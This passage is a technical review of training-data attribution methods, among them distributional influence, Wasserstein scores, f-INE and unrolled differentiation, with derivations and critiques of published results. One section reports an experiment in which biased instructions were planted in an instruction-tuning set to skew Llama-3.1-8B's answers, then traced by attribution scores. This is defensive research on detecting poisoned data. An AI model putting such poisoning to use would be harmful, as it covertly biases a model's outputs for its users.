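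The Wasserstein version of the score also distinguished methods that ordinary LDS could not. Replacing a block-diagonal Hessian, which ignores interactions between blocks of parameters, with the full Hessian made a visible difference only under Wasserstein LDS. Another case involved EK-FAC, a compact approximation to the Hessian for large networks. Earlier work had found that such approximations can predict effects in the right order but at the wrong scale. Ordinary LDS cannot detect this error because multiplying every prediction by ten doesn't change the ranking. In the variance formula, the same change multiplies the first term by ten and the second by a hundred, which can change the ranking.

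Mlodozeniec and colleagues correct the scale with a single multiplier, chosen so that applying the true Hessian to a training gradient and then applying the rescaled approximate inverse returns roughly the original gradient. This requires no retraining. The correction left the ordinary LDS unchanged and slightly improved the variance and Wasserstein scores. It also made the predicted distributions look reasonable when plotted, which matters to anyone who wants to know the size of an effect as well as its rank.

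They call the benchmark preliminary, and 20 subsets is a small number for comparing methods. For a single test input, the rank correlation between two unrelated sets of 20 values has a standard error of about 0.23. Averaging over many test inputs reduces the error only partly, because all the inputs share the same 20 subsets. Large gaps between methods are probably real, but small ones could disappear with a different draw of subsets.

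Mlodozeniec and colleagues recommend Wasserstein LDS as the default test and write that it adds almost no computation. This is true for someone who has already trained 50 models per subset. Many LDS tests use one model per subset, which gives no information about spread, or five, which gives a variance with a standard error of about 70%. These tests would need many more training runs to use Wasserstein LDS.

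Unlike the difference in means, the Wasserstein distance is also biased when estimated from samples. Two finite samples from the same distribution differ, so the estimated distance is positive even when the true distance is zero. For two samples of 50 from the full-data distribution in the A and B example, the root-mean-square distance would be at least 0.024, about half of A's true influence. Removing a single example from a large dataset may have a far smaller effect. In their leave-one-out experiment, Mlodozeniec and colleagues needed hundreds of seeds to reliably estimate even the shift in the mean.

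### The choice of difference as a value judgement

Under this definition, an example has influence only relative to a chosen Δ. One could object that this turns an empirical question into a value judgement. Suppose a company pays data owners according to their data's influence on a model. In the example above, B's owner would receive nothing under mean influence and twice as much as A's owner under Wasserstein influence, and more training runs could not settle which payment is right.

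Mlodozeniec and colleagues accept that different data may be most influential depending on how one measures the discrepancy, and their conference poster lists this among the paper's main insights. The objection also applies to older work, since a researcher who reports an average removal effect has chosen the mean as the measure, usually without defending the choice. Once a researcher has chosen the measure Δ, the training recipe and the data determine an example's influence, which can be checked by retraining.

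Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue for Wasserstein distance as a default because it detects changes that the mean misses. That is a sound argument for benchmarks, but the distance has no sign, so an example that lowers the loss by 0.05 gets the same score as one that raises it by 0.05. A person deciding which data to delete needs to know the direction. When they removed training images to improve a classifier, Mlodozeniec and colleagues selected the images by mean influence.

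Both measures also depend on the units. Recording the probability of the correct answer instead of its logarithm can change which example ranks first, even though the models are the same. Measures based on how well an observer could tell the two distributions apart, such as the trade-off curves in *f-INE*, are not affected by this change.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) groups distributional attribution with Bae and colleagues' work on influence functions because both separate the quantity to be estimated from the method of estimating it. The paper makes the same separation for learners whose behaviour affects the data they receive later. For such a learner, changing the weight of one example can alter the later data as well as the model, and the paper counts the change in later data as part of the quantity to be estimated. Mlodozeniec and colleagues' definition of distributional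 influence does not cover this case because it assumes that the dataset is fixed apart from the removed example.

### Comparing distributions without pairing runs

Distributional influence compares the marginal distributions of outcomes with and without an example. It does not match individual runs across the two distributions, so it cannot show how any particular model would have changed. Suppose half of all seeds lead to a loss of 0.40 and the other half to 0.60, and removing an example switches every seed to the other outcome. With the seed held fixed, the removal effect is always +0.20 or −0.20. The distribution of losses stays the same, so the distributional influence is zero for any sensible Δ.

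The Wasserstein distance is a lower bound on the root-mean-square removal effect when runs are matched by seed. It is the smallest root-mean-square difference over all ways of pairing the two sets of outcomes, and matching by seed is one of those ways. In the switching example, the distance is 0 and the matched effect is 0.20.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues give practical reasons for not pairing runs by seed. Training can be chaotic, so a tiny change in the data may send a run with the same seed to a distant region of parameter space. With a fixed batch size, removing one example can also change the step at which other examples appear. Two runs may then have little in common besides the seed, and the difference between them would depend partly on how the software builds its batches. Careful matching, as in the *LoRIF* experiments, avoids the batching problem but not the sensitivity to small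 changes in the data.

Whether the loss of pairing matters depends on the question. A developer deciding whether to include a dataset in the next training run needs to know what the recipe tends to produce, so the distributional answer fits. Someone who wants to know why a deployed chatbot repeats a false claim is asking about one existing model. *MAGIC* makes the same distinction, and adds that a nearly perfect method for single models could also predict average behaviour by averaging its results over many seeds. The effect on a single model can't be recovered from the two distributions, because many different pairings of runs are compatible with them.

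## Influence as a test between two training outcomes

Wasserstein distance and the difference in means measure how far removing an example shifts the outcomes of training. *f-INE* (ICLR 2026) instead measures how easily an observer could detect the shift. Suppose someone flips a coin to decide whether to remove an example, trains a model, and shows the observer only the resulting measurement. The example was influential if the observer can usually tell whether it was removed, and not influential if the observer can only guess.

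Let P be the distribution of the measurement with the example in the training data, and Q the distribution without it. The null hypothesis is that the example was present. The observer makes a type I error (a false alarm) by declaring the example removed when it was present, and a type II error by missing a removal. An observer who declares removal more readily misses fewer removals but raises more false alarms. The trade-off function gives the lowest type II error rate β that any decision rule φ can reach while keeping its type I error rate at or below α:

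$$T(P,Q)(\alpha) = \inf_\phi\{\beta_\phi : \alpha_\phi \le \alpha\}.$$

If P and Q are identical, the curve is the straight line 1 − α, which is the result of guessing. If they do not overlap, the curve is zero everywhere. *f-INE* calls this curve the example's f-influence.

A whole curve per example is awkward to work with, so *f-INE* uses a one-parameter family. An example has Gaussian influence μ if telling P from Q is exactly as hard as telling a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 from one with mean μ and the same standard deviation. The curve is then

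$$G_\mu(\alpha) = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \mu\big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For the five-run table, dividing the mean effect by the standard deviation within a column gives a μ of about 0.28, if the losses are normal. An observer who accepts a 5% rate of false alarms would then detect the removal about 9% of the time.

The trade-off curve doesn't show the direction of an influence, because a shift of +1 is exactly as easy to detect as a shift of −1. *f-INE* nevertheless treats the sign of μ as that direction. Its published definition computes μ as $\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(T(P,Q)(\alpha))$, which is never negative because the best rule does at least as well as guessing. A signed score requires a rule with a fixed direction, such as declaring removal only when the measurement is high.

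### The debt to differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much an algorithm's output can reveal about whether a particular record was in its data. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) states this limit as a trade-off curve, f. A training procedure meets the standard if, for every pair of datasets that differ in one record, an attacker's curve lies on or above f. As *Identification, Amplification and Measurement* (2022) explains, the Gaussian version reduces the standard to a single parameter, μ, and the attacker's task becomes telling two normal distributions apart from one observation.

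A privacy guarantee describes a training procedure in the worst case over all datasets and records, whereas an influence score describes one example in one dataset. A procedure with a guarantee of μ = 1 can therefore be run on a dataset in which almost every example has an influence near zero. Overestimating the privacy leak is still safe, but overestimating an example's influence may lead someone to delete the wrong data.

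### Two removals with the same mean

*f-INE* uses two suspect data points, d₁ and d₂, to illustrate why ranking examples is difficult. Removing d₁ raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points in every run. Removing d₂ raises it by 1 percentage point in one run out of ten and has no effect in the rest. The mean gain is 0.1 percentage points for both.

Removing d₁ is better for someone who plans to retrain once, because the gain is certain, but removing d₂ is better for someone who plans to train many models and keep the best. With ten runs, removing d₂ has a 65% chance of producing at least one large gain, so the best model improves by 0.65 points on average, compared with 0.1 for d₁. The equal means therefore don't determine which point is more harmful.

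*f-INE* argues that the trade-off curves of d₁ and d₂ cross, so that neither point is more influential at every error rate. That depends on background noise, which the example leaves out. If accuracy were otherwise constant, an observer would detect the removal of d₁ every time and the removal of d₂ only one time in ten without false alarms, and d₁ would rank higher throughout. Adding normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 points makes the curves cross:

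| False alarm rate | Chance of detecting the removal of d₁ | Chance of detecting the removal of d₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 11% |
| 5% | 13% | 15% |
| 10% | 22% | 19% |
| 30% | 49% | 37% |

f-influence measures how detectable an effect is rather than how large it is. Without noise, for example, d₁ has infinite Gaussian influence even though removing it gains only a tenth of a point.

### Composing many training steps

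The proposed repair relies on the fact that training consists of many small steps. If an observer sees the results of two independent experiments with trade-off curves f and g, *f-INE* writes the curve for both results together as f ⊗ g. For Gaussian curves, the combined parameter is $\sqrt{\mu_1^2 + \mu_2^2}$, so k equal steps give μ√k. For example, 100 steps with μ = 0.1 combine to μ = 1.

*Gaussian Differential Privacy* proves a central limit theorem for such combinations. The best test adds up the evidence from each step, and a sum of many small independent terms is approximately normal. If no single step reveals much, the combined curve therefore approaches a Gaussian curve, whatever the shapes of the individual steps' curves. Gaussian curves with different μ meet only at their endpoints, so *f-INE* concludes that the examples in a long training run can be ranked by μ alone.

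The proof does not support that conclusion, because it only bounds the influence. Under the composition theorem, an example's influence on the whole run is at most f₁ ⊗ … ⊗ fₖ. That curve is for an observer who sees every intermediate step, and someone who sees only the finished model has less information. Training can also erase an early effect, as it appears to have done with the inserted row in Speck and Shepard's experiment, so an example whose effect is erased could have the same bound as one whose effect lasts. The theorem shows that the bounds become Gaussian and can be ranked, but the true curves can still cross. In particular, nothing rules out an example like d₂, whose removal leads to a large change in one run out of ten.

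*f-INE* uses two definitions of an f-influential example. In the main text, the example's trade-off curve must equal f. In the appendix proofs and the poster, the curve only has to lie on or above f. Under this weaker condition, an example is f-influential for every curve below its own, including the curve that is zero everywhere, so f no longer identifies a single influence.

The limit theorem also has conditions that ordinary training does not meet. The version in *f-INE* requires each step's curve to stay the same when the two hypotheses are swapped. *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) notes that steps using random batches don't meet this requirement, and proves a version without it. A harder problem is that ordinary training lacks the random noise that private training adds to every step. Without that noise, a batch containing the example generally moves the parameters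 to a point that no other batch would reach. An observer who sees every step could then tell with certainty that the example was present, so the evidence per step is infinite instead of small.

### Estimating the score within one run

*f-INE* notes that estimating μ directly would take hundreds of training runs with the example and hundreds without it. The proposed algorithm collects its samples during training instead:

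1. Start a main model and an auxiliary model from random parameters, and train both on the full dataset.
2. After each pass over the data, draw two random batches from the other examples and add the example in question to one of them.
3. For each batch, average the dot products between the gradient of the test loss and the gradients of the training losses. Multiplied by the learning rate, this average approximates how much one step on the batch would lower the test loss.
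4. Subtract the auxiliary model's values from the main model's to remove trends that the two share. This leaves a list O of values from batches with the example and a list O′ of values from batches without it.
5. For each possible threshold, take α as the share of O above it and β as the share of O′ below it, and compute $\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta)$.
6. Report the μ with the largest magnitude.

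The computation grows with the product of the numbers of passes, examples and parameters, as it does for TracIn. *f-INE* describes this as a single training run, although the auxiliary model requires a second one.

Both lists come from models that have already trained on the example, and they differ only in whether one more step would include it, so O′ is not a sample from Q. Standard privacy audits insert records at random and repeat the training, as *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) describes, so some runs exclude a given record. The values in each list also come from one pair of starting points, so their spread reflects changes during training and the choice of batches, not the variation between separate runs that the definition concerns.

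*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that gradient similarity can replace retraining. In two controlled settings, it ranked training examples by the effect of a single gradient step and by the effect of re-optimising the model, estimated with an inverse Hessian. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a Kendall's τ (a rank correlation) of 0.043 and 0.058, while rankings from one step and from five steps agreed closely, at 0.957 and 0.970. These results show that short-term and long-term effects can differ greatly, but the evidence against replacing retraining is indirect because the inverse-Hessian response is itself an estimate and f-INE combines values from many points in training.

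One example also has little weight in a batch. *f-INE* uses batches of 64 for its language-model experiment, so the added example contributes 1/65 of the average. If the similarities in a batch vary independently, the standard deviation of their average is one-eighth that of a single similarity. A μ of 1 corresponds to shifting the average by one of the average's standard deviations, so an example would need a similarity about eight standard deviations above the mean to reach it.

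Reporting the largest μ makes the score sensitive to chance. With 100 independent values in each list and no true difference, the standard error of μ is about 0.18 at a threshold in the middle of the values and about 0.4 at one that only 2% exceed. Searching all thresholds therefore tends to select an extreme one, where μ is noisiest. If no value in O exceeds the threshold, the formula gives an infinite μ, and the published pseudocode does not correct for this. If the curve were exactly Gaussian, μ would be the same at every threshold and the search would be unnecessary.

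### Consistency and poisoned data

The scores are much more consistent than those of older methods. *f-INE* trained a small network on part of MNIST with different seeds and measured the overlap between the sets of selected examples, where 1 means identical sets. The poster gives 0.938 for f-INE, 0.736 for TRAK, 0.567 for influence functions and 0.564 for TracIn. In another test, swapping the positions of two training images lowered the influence-function score of one of them from 8.65 to 3.42, while its f-INE score fell only from 2.76 to 2.44.

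Consistency does not establish accuracy, as with Grad-Cos in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments. Vary and colleagues distinguish noise in retrained models from noise in an attribution method's own scores. Agreement between seeds shows only that the scores have little noise. *f-INE* does not compare its scores with the results of retraining without the examples.

With 20% of the MNIST labels changed at random, f-INE found mislabelled images better than TRAK and influence functions, by an average of 13.85% and 3.83% respectively, but beat TracIn by only 0.05%. On CIFAR-10, it again performed about as well as TracIn. For finding mislabelled images, f-INE's hypothesis test added almost nothing to the gradient similarities that both methods use.

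The language-model experiment gives better results. *f-INE* added 50 biased instructions about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion to LIMA, an instruction-tuning dataset, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the result. Negative answers to the test questions, ten per topic, rose by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion. The f-INE algorithm then scored the training examples using 100 checkpoints from each of three runs. For Biden, the top fifth of its ranking contained more than 60% of the biased instructions, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn adapted to language models. The difference is about eight of the 50 instructions. The scores also varied less between seeds, with an average ratio of standard deviation to absolute mean 64% lower than for LESS. Part of that gap may come from the ratio itself, which becomes very large when a method's mean scores are close to zero.

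*f-INE* attributes its advantage to the tails of the distributions. One subtly biased story about Biden's childhood scored 2.64 with f-INE and 0.04 with LESS, because O and O′ had similar means but O′ had a long right tail. This example undermines the theoretical argument for using μ, because two normal distributions with μ = 2.64 would have very different means. The score therefore describes a difference in shape that no Gaussian curve represents. The tail is also in the unexpected distribution. A poisoned example should raise the similarity of the batches that include it, but according to the pseudocode, O′ comes from batches without the story. The poster defines P and Q in the opposite order, so the labels may have been swapped.

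### Leave-one-out distinguishability

An earlier paper, *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning* (Ye, Borovykh and colleagues, 2023), combines influence and privacy in one definition. It defines an example's effect as the statistical distance between the distributions of predictions after training with and without that example. When the distance is the difference in means, it measures influence. For privacy, the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average strength of the evidence that one prediction provides about which distribution it came from.

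Instead of retraining, Ye and colleagues model the predictions as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. A randomly initialised network approaches such a process as its layers become infinitely wide. A kernel K, calculated from the network's architecture, gives the covariance between the outputs for any two inputs. Given training inputs D with labels y and label noise of variance σ², the prediction at a query q is normal with

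$$\text{mean } K_{qD}(K_{DD}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y, \qquad \text{variance } K_{qq} - K_{qD}(K_{DD}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}K_{Dq}.$$

Computing both with and without an example gives the two distributions directly. If $v_{\text{in}}$ and $v_{\text{out}}$ are the variances with and without the example, and δ is the difference in means, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{v_{\text{out}}}{v_{\text{in}}} - 1 - \ln\frac{v_{\text{out}}}{v_{\text{in}}} + \frac{\delta^2}{v_{\text{in}}}\right).$$

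If the variances are equal, the KL divergence reduces to μ²/2, where μ is the Gaussian influence. If removal leaves the mean unchanged but quadruples the variance, the divergence is 0.81, the same as for a shift in the mean alone with μ = 1.27. Ye and colleagues found that such changes in variance matter in practice. Some examples barely moved the mean prediction but were easy targets for membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a record was in the training data. KL divergence tracked the attack's success much better than the difference in means did.

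Ye and colleagues also checked the method against retraining. For 90 randomly chosen examples, they measured how much removing each one changed the networks' prediction for that same example. The Gaussian-process estimate correlated with the measured change better than influence functions or TracIn did, and took 40 GPU minutes instead of 100 GPU hours. They rescaled all the estimates to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison doesn't test whether the predicted sizes were right. It also covers only each example's effect on its own prediction, which is usually its largest effect. The Gaussian-process model is an idealisation, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks perform differently.

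*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) also uses a Gaussian process, but scores examples by how much removing them increases the entropy of a prediction. For a single normal prediction, the increase is $\tfrac12\ln(v_{\text{out}}/v_{\text{in}})$, which ignores the shift in the mean. The variance formula above contains no labels, which helps explain why an example's score reflects how much it reduces uncertainty, not how unusual its label is.

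### Exact curves and chance maxima

*Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) derives the trade-off curve of a single example in linear regression. It holds that example fixed and draws the rest of the dataset at random, so the randomness comes from the other data instead of the seed. For large datasets, including the example multiplies its loss by a constant below 1. That constant depends on the example's leverage, which measures how unusual its features are. The curve also depends on the structural error, the distance between the example's label and the true regression line.

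In a regression with 1,000 examples and 100 features, including an example of average leverage in the training data reduces its prediction error by 10%. If the example's structural error equals the standard deviation of the label noise, the reduction is about 0.3 standard deviations of the prediction error. If its structural error is three times as large, the reduction is about 0.9. An outlier's presence in the training data is therefore much easier to detect than a typical example's, and a single worst-case guarantee does not capture this difference. Dorseuil and colleagues extend the score to deep networks by applying it to the last layer of one trained model. In tests against attacks that train many models, the score identified the most exposed examples better than training loss or gradient size did.

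One of thousands of examples will always rank highest, even if all the differences are due to chance. For least-squares regression, *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) derives how large the maximum influence should be under ordinary sampling variation. For sets of constant size and heavy-tailed data, the maximum follows a Fréchet distribution, which is also heavy-tailed, so a very large maximum may be unremarkable. *f-INE* has no comparable threshold for the highest score in a dataset.

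## Predicting the changed distribution without retraining

Mlodozeniec and colleagues estimate distributional influence without retraining for every example. They take models trained on the full data, calculate how removing a given example would change each model's parameters, and shift the parameters accordingly. The shifted models serve as approximate samples from the distribution of models trained without that example.

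With r as the response and N as the number of training examples, the procedure has three steps:

1. Train models on the full dataset with different seeds, and calculate each model's response r to example k.
2. Add r/N to each model's parameters, or add $\frac{1}{N}\nabla m^\top r$ to its measurement.
3. Compute the chosen difference Δ between the original measurements and the shifted ones.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues tried this on 50 networks trained on UCI Concrete, with a random tenth of the data removed. The retrained networks' measurements were closer to the predicted measurements than to the original ones, in both mean and Wasserstein distance.

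Small local shifts to trained models can predict the distribution after one example is removed, even if the shifted models don't match those that the same seeds would produce after retraining. In the earlier example, removal moves every seed with a loss of 0.40 to 0.60 and vice versa, so a method that predicts no shift gets the distribution right even though it is wrong about every run.

### Carrying the response through training

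Unrolled differentiation calculates the response during training. Let $\eta_t$ be the learning rate at step t and B the batch size, and let $\delta_n^t$ be 1 if example n is in the batch and 0 otherwise. Give example k the weight $1 - N\varepsilon$, so that $\varepsilon = 1/N$ removes it. Differentiating the training step with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives a joint recursion for the parameters and the response:

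$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta_t}{B}\sum_n \delta_n^t\,\nabla \ell_n(\theta_t),$$

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\,r_t + \eta_t\,\frac{N}{B}\,\delta_k^t\,\nabla \ell_k(\theta_t).$$

Here $H_t$ is the Hessian of the mean loss on the batch, and $r_0 = 0$ because the starting parameters don't depend on the data. The last term is nonzero only when the batch contains example k. It pushes the response in the direction the parameters would have moved without that example's contribution. The first term carries earlier pushes forward, shrinking them in directions where the loss curves upward.

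The recursion printed by Mlodozeniec and colleagues omits the factor N, so its response is N times smaller than their definition requires. The sign of the response also changes in parts of their appendix. The version above follows the convention of the first section, where r/N is the estimated shift in the parameters after removal.

The usual way to differentiate through training works backwards from the final parameters and needs the parameters from every step. By 2024, the largest model on which anyone had used exact unrolling had 300,000 parameters, according to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024). The recursion works forwards and needs only the current $\theta_t$ and $r_t$, so its memory use does not grow with the length of training. The Hessian appears only in a product with $r_t$, which software can compute without building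 the matrix.

The drawback is that each example, or each group to be removed together, needs its own response. Covering all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images individually would require keeping 50,000 vectors, each as large as the model. Working backwards has the opposite limitation, since one pass gives the effects of all the examples but only on a single measurement. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) studies how to estimate a matrix of such effects with limited resources.

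A case with one parameter shows how the response changes during training. Suppose training starts at the minimum of the mean loss, where the curvature is 2. The loss on example k has a slope of 1 there, which the other examples' slopes cancel. If every batch contains the whole dataset and the learning rate is 0.1, the parameter does not move and the response follows $r_{t+1} = 0.8\,r_t + 0.1$. The table compares this response with those for zero and negative curvature.

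| Steps | Curvature 2 | Curvature 0 | Curvature −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.244 | 0.3 | 0.364 |
| 10 | 0.446 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 10 | about 41 million |

With curvature 2, the response approaches 0.5, the slope divided by the curvature, which is the value the influence function gives. Removing this example from a dataset of 1,000 would shift the parameter by about 0.0005. With zero curvature, nothing pulls the parameter back, so the response grows by 0.1 at every step without limit. With negative curvature, as at a saddle point, each step amplifies the earlier changes to the parameter.

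### Convergence to the influence function

The first column of the table illustrates the main theoretical result of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, their Theorem 2. Write $H^+$ for the pseudoinverse of the Hessian of the mean loss, which inverts the Hessian in curved directions and gives zero in flat ones. The flat directions make up the Hessian's null space. For runs that converge to local minima, the theorem states that the pair $(\theta_t, r_t)$ converges with probability 1 to the set of pairs

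$$\big(\theta^*,\; H^+\nabla \ell_k(\theta^*) + v\big),$$

where θ* is a local minimum and v is any vector in the null space. The response therefore approaches the influence function at the minimum that the run reached, plus a part in the flat directions that may never settle. The theorem has six assumptions:

- The Hessian of the mean loss and the gradient of $\ell_k$ are bounded and do not change too abruptly.
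- The learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.
- The parameters and the response stay bounded during training.
- At every local minimum, the gradient of $\ell_k$ has no component in the flat directions.
- The nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian at the minima are not arbitrarily close to zero.
- Near the minima, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) converges quickly and uniformly.

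These assumptions allow multiple minima. Fifty runs can end at 50 different minima, each with its own influence function and shift. The fourth assumption excludes the middle column of the table, where an example pushes the parameters along a flat direction. This assumption holds automatically for symmetries that leave both the mean loss and example k's loss unchanged. In generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, the response has no null-space part at any stage, so it converges exactly to the influence function.

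The proof compares training with a pair of differential equations, $\dot\theta = -\nabla L$ and $\dot r = -Hr + \nabla \ell_k$. Once the parameters settle, the response $r$ approaches $H^+\nabla \ell_k$ in every curved direction, at a rate proportional to the curvature. The shrinking learning rates average out the noise from random batches, so the actual training steps eventually follow the equations.

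Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the theorem on UCI Concrete, using a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. Across 103 test inputs, the linear correlation between the changes predicted by unrolled differentiation and by influence functions reached about 90% late in training. The two agreed more closely at lower learning rates. Dropping the null-space part of the response made almost no difference, because the network's output barely depended on those directions. The test compares two estimates, so it supports the claim that they converge but doesn't show that either predicts the results of retraining.

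### Training that stops

Few practical training runs meet the condition on learning rates, which requires the rates to have an infinite sum and their squares to have a finite sum. A constant rate fails the second requirement, and a schedule that falls to zero at a planned last step fails the first.

Under a constant learning rate, the response never stops fluctuating. In the one-parameter case, if example k appears in only one batch in a hundred on average, with the curvature and slope unchanged, each appearance adds 10 to the response, which then shrinks by a fifth per step until the next appearance. The average is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is about 1.7, so the response of any one run depends mainly on how recently the example appeared. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 reduces the standard deviation to 0.5. An influence function calculated from the final parameters gives the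 average and contains no information about timing. For a language model that passes over its data only once, it therefore cannot account for whether a document came first or last.

Stopping early also changes the response in directions with little curvature. The networks in the larger UCI Concrete experiments trained for 580 steps. Weight decay gave otherwise flat directions a curvature of only 0.00001. At the learning rate and momentum used, the response in such a direction would need about 300,000 steps to get most of the way to its limit.

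Bae and colleagues had already connected finite training to influence functions with a method called SOURCE. It divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each one. It also treats the random variation at different steps as independent, and averages over the possible batches. If a segment has K steps at learning rate η, the response to example k in a direction with curvature σ is the gradient multiplied by

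$$\frac{1 - e^{-\eta K \sigma}}{\sigma}.$$

When the curvature σ is large, this factor is close to 1/σ, as in the influence function. In a flat direction it equals ηK, which is 10 after 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, matching the table. Later segments multiply the result by $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$, so the effects of early examples fade in sharply curved directions and persist in flat ones.

The factor behaves much like 1/(σ + λ) with λ = 1/(ηK), the damped inverse that researchers already used to make influence functions computable. Bae and colleagues therefore interpreted damping as an approximation to stopping after a finite number of steps, with the length of training determining how much damping to use. The pseudoinverse in Theorem 2 gives flat directions a response of zero instead of ηK. The choice between the two inverses hardly mattered on UCI Concrete, but it could matter for a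 measurement that depends on flat directions.

SOURCE needs only a few saved checkpoints. Bae and colleagues used six, so it took about six times as much compute as influence functions with the same Hessian approximation. They tested it on models of up to 120 million parameters and report that it predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods, especially when training had not converged or had several stages. SOURCE estimates the average effect over random batches from a fixed starting point, and its scores can also be averaged over separate runs. It is therefore an estimate of mean influence, although it was published before the distributional definition. Averaging over batches removes some of the variation between runs that is needed to predict the spread.

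### Removing a whole example

The response is a derivative at the example's full weight, but removing the example reduces its weight to zero. In linear regression, the exact shift in the parameters is the influence function's first-order estimate divided by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage. For the average in the first section, h is 1/N and the error is negligible. For an unusual example with a leverage of 0.5, the estimate is only half the true shift.

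The estimate can fail completely if a parameter depends on only one example, as the parameters for a rare word might when a single document contains it. Suppose such a parameter starts at 0 and the document's loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$. With any positive weight on the document, enough training brings the parameter to 1, so the response to a small change in weight tends to zero as training continues. Removing the document leaves the parameter at 0, but the influence function predicts no change, even though Theorem 2 holds. Any example that a network fits perfectly raises the same concern, because its gradient is zero at the end of training.

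Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how well first-order estimates predict real removals. They left one example out of a single training step, continued with the same batches, and recorded the change in the loss on a validation example. Existing formulas assume plain stochastic gradient descent, but the models used AdamW, a common optimiser that rescales each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared the rank correlations of both with the true changes:

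| Model and data | Learning rate | Standard formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

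The correction helped everywhere, but the remaining error grew with the learning rate and the number of training steps after the removal. On MNIST, the estimates ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly when the removal came just before the end of training. Lee and colleagues also found that the accuracy of *MAGIC*, which differentiates through a single run, depends on the training recipe.

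Long training therefore brings the response closer to the influence function but makes it a worse guide to the effect of actual removal in a matched run. These results are compatible because Theorem 2 compares two derivatives, whereas Deng and colleagues compare a derivative with a real change. Their test is also stricter than the distributional one because it requires the right answer for each run. Their formula estimates the size of the error without retraining, and its rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89. A similar check could flag shifted models that are unlikely to be good draws from the new distribution.

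### Runs that switch between minima

Local shifts also miss changes in how many runs reach each minimum. Let the mean loss be $(\theta^2-1)^2/4$. It has minima at −1 and 1, each with curvature 2, and a local maximum at 0. Let example k's loss be θ, which has slope 1 everywhere. If training starts at a random point between −2 and 2 and takes very small steps, half the runs end at each minimum.

Subtracting 0.01θ from the mean loss moves both minima right by 0.005, as the influence function predicts. It also moves the ridge left by 0.01, so 50.25% of runs now end at the right-hand minimum. The extra 0.25% of runs land two units further right, which raises the average final parameter by another 0.005. The true change in the average is 0.01, and the influence function accounts for only half of it.

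In this example, the response converges to the influence function for every run that does not start exactly on the ridge. Shifting each model by the correct response for its run can therefore still give the wrong distribution. In practice, unrolled differentiation over a long run also misses half of the change, because that half comes from very large responses in the very few runs that start almost on the ridge.

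Mlodozeniec and colleagues' Theorem 3 works with distributions directly. It replaces the distribution of trained models with a Boltzmann distribution,

$$p_\varepsilon(\theta) \propto e^{-\beta\,(L(\theta) - \varepsilon \ell_k(\theta))},$$

where β is the inverse temperature. A higher β, meaning a lower temperature, concentrates the probability where the loss is lowest. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to gradient steps, has this as its limiting distribution, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that it closely resembles ordinary training.

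The theorem considers smooth maps that move each θ to θ + εr(θ), with r bounded. It judges a map by the KL divergence between the moved distribution and the true new one, divided by β as β goes to infinity. For small enough ε, a map that equals the influence function at the global minima does at least as well as any map that doesn't. At low temperature, the choice of r affects this criterion mainly through the average over the minima of

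$$\varepsilon^2\left(\tfrac12\, r^\top H r - r^\top \nabla \ell_k\right).$$

With curvature 2 and slope 1, the bracket is r² − r, which is smallest at r = 0.5, the influence function again.

Some assumptions are technical: the losses have bounded first, second and third derivatives, the distributions exist, the mean loss attains its minimum, and the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian there are bounded away from zero. The third assumption is more restrictive because it makes example k's loss the same at every global minimum, which excludes any example whose removal would favour one minimum over another.

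Suppose two minima, A and B, have equal mean loss and equal probability, but example k's loss is 0.5 higher at A. Removing the example multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{0.5\beta/N}$. With β = N, as in a Bayesian posterior with a flat prior, the probability of A rises from 50% to about 62%. In the low-temperature limit that the theorem uses, it rises to 100%. A map that makes only small local shifts cannot move models from B to A, so the theorem needs the assumption. The assumption excludes examples whose removal shifts probability between otherwise equally good solutions, even though such examples are influential in an obvious sense.

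Dividing by β also discards any part of the KL divergence that does not grow with β, such as a moderate change in how probability spreads along a valley of equally good models. The theorem's "best" therefore means best by a coarse criterion, for a distribution that real training may not follow.

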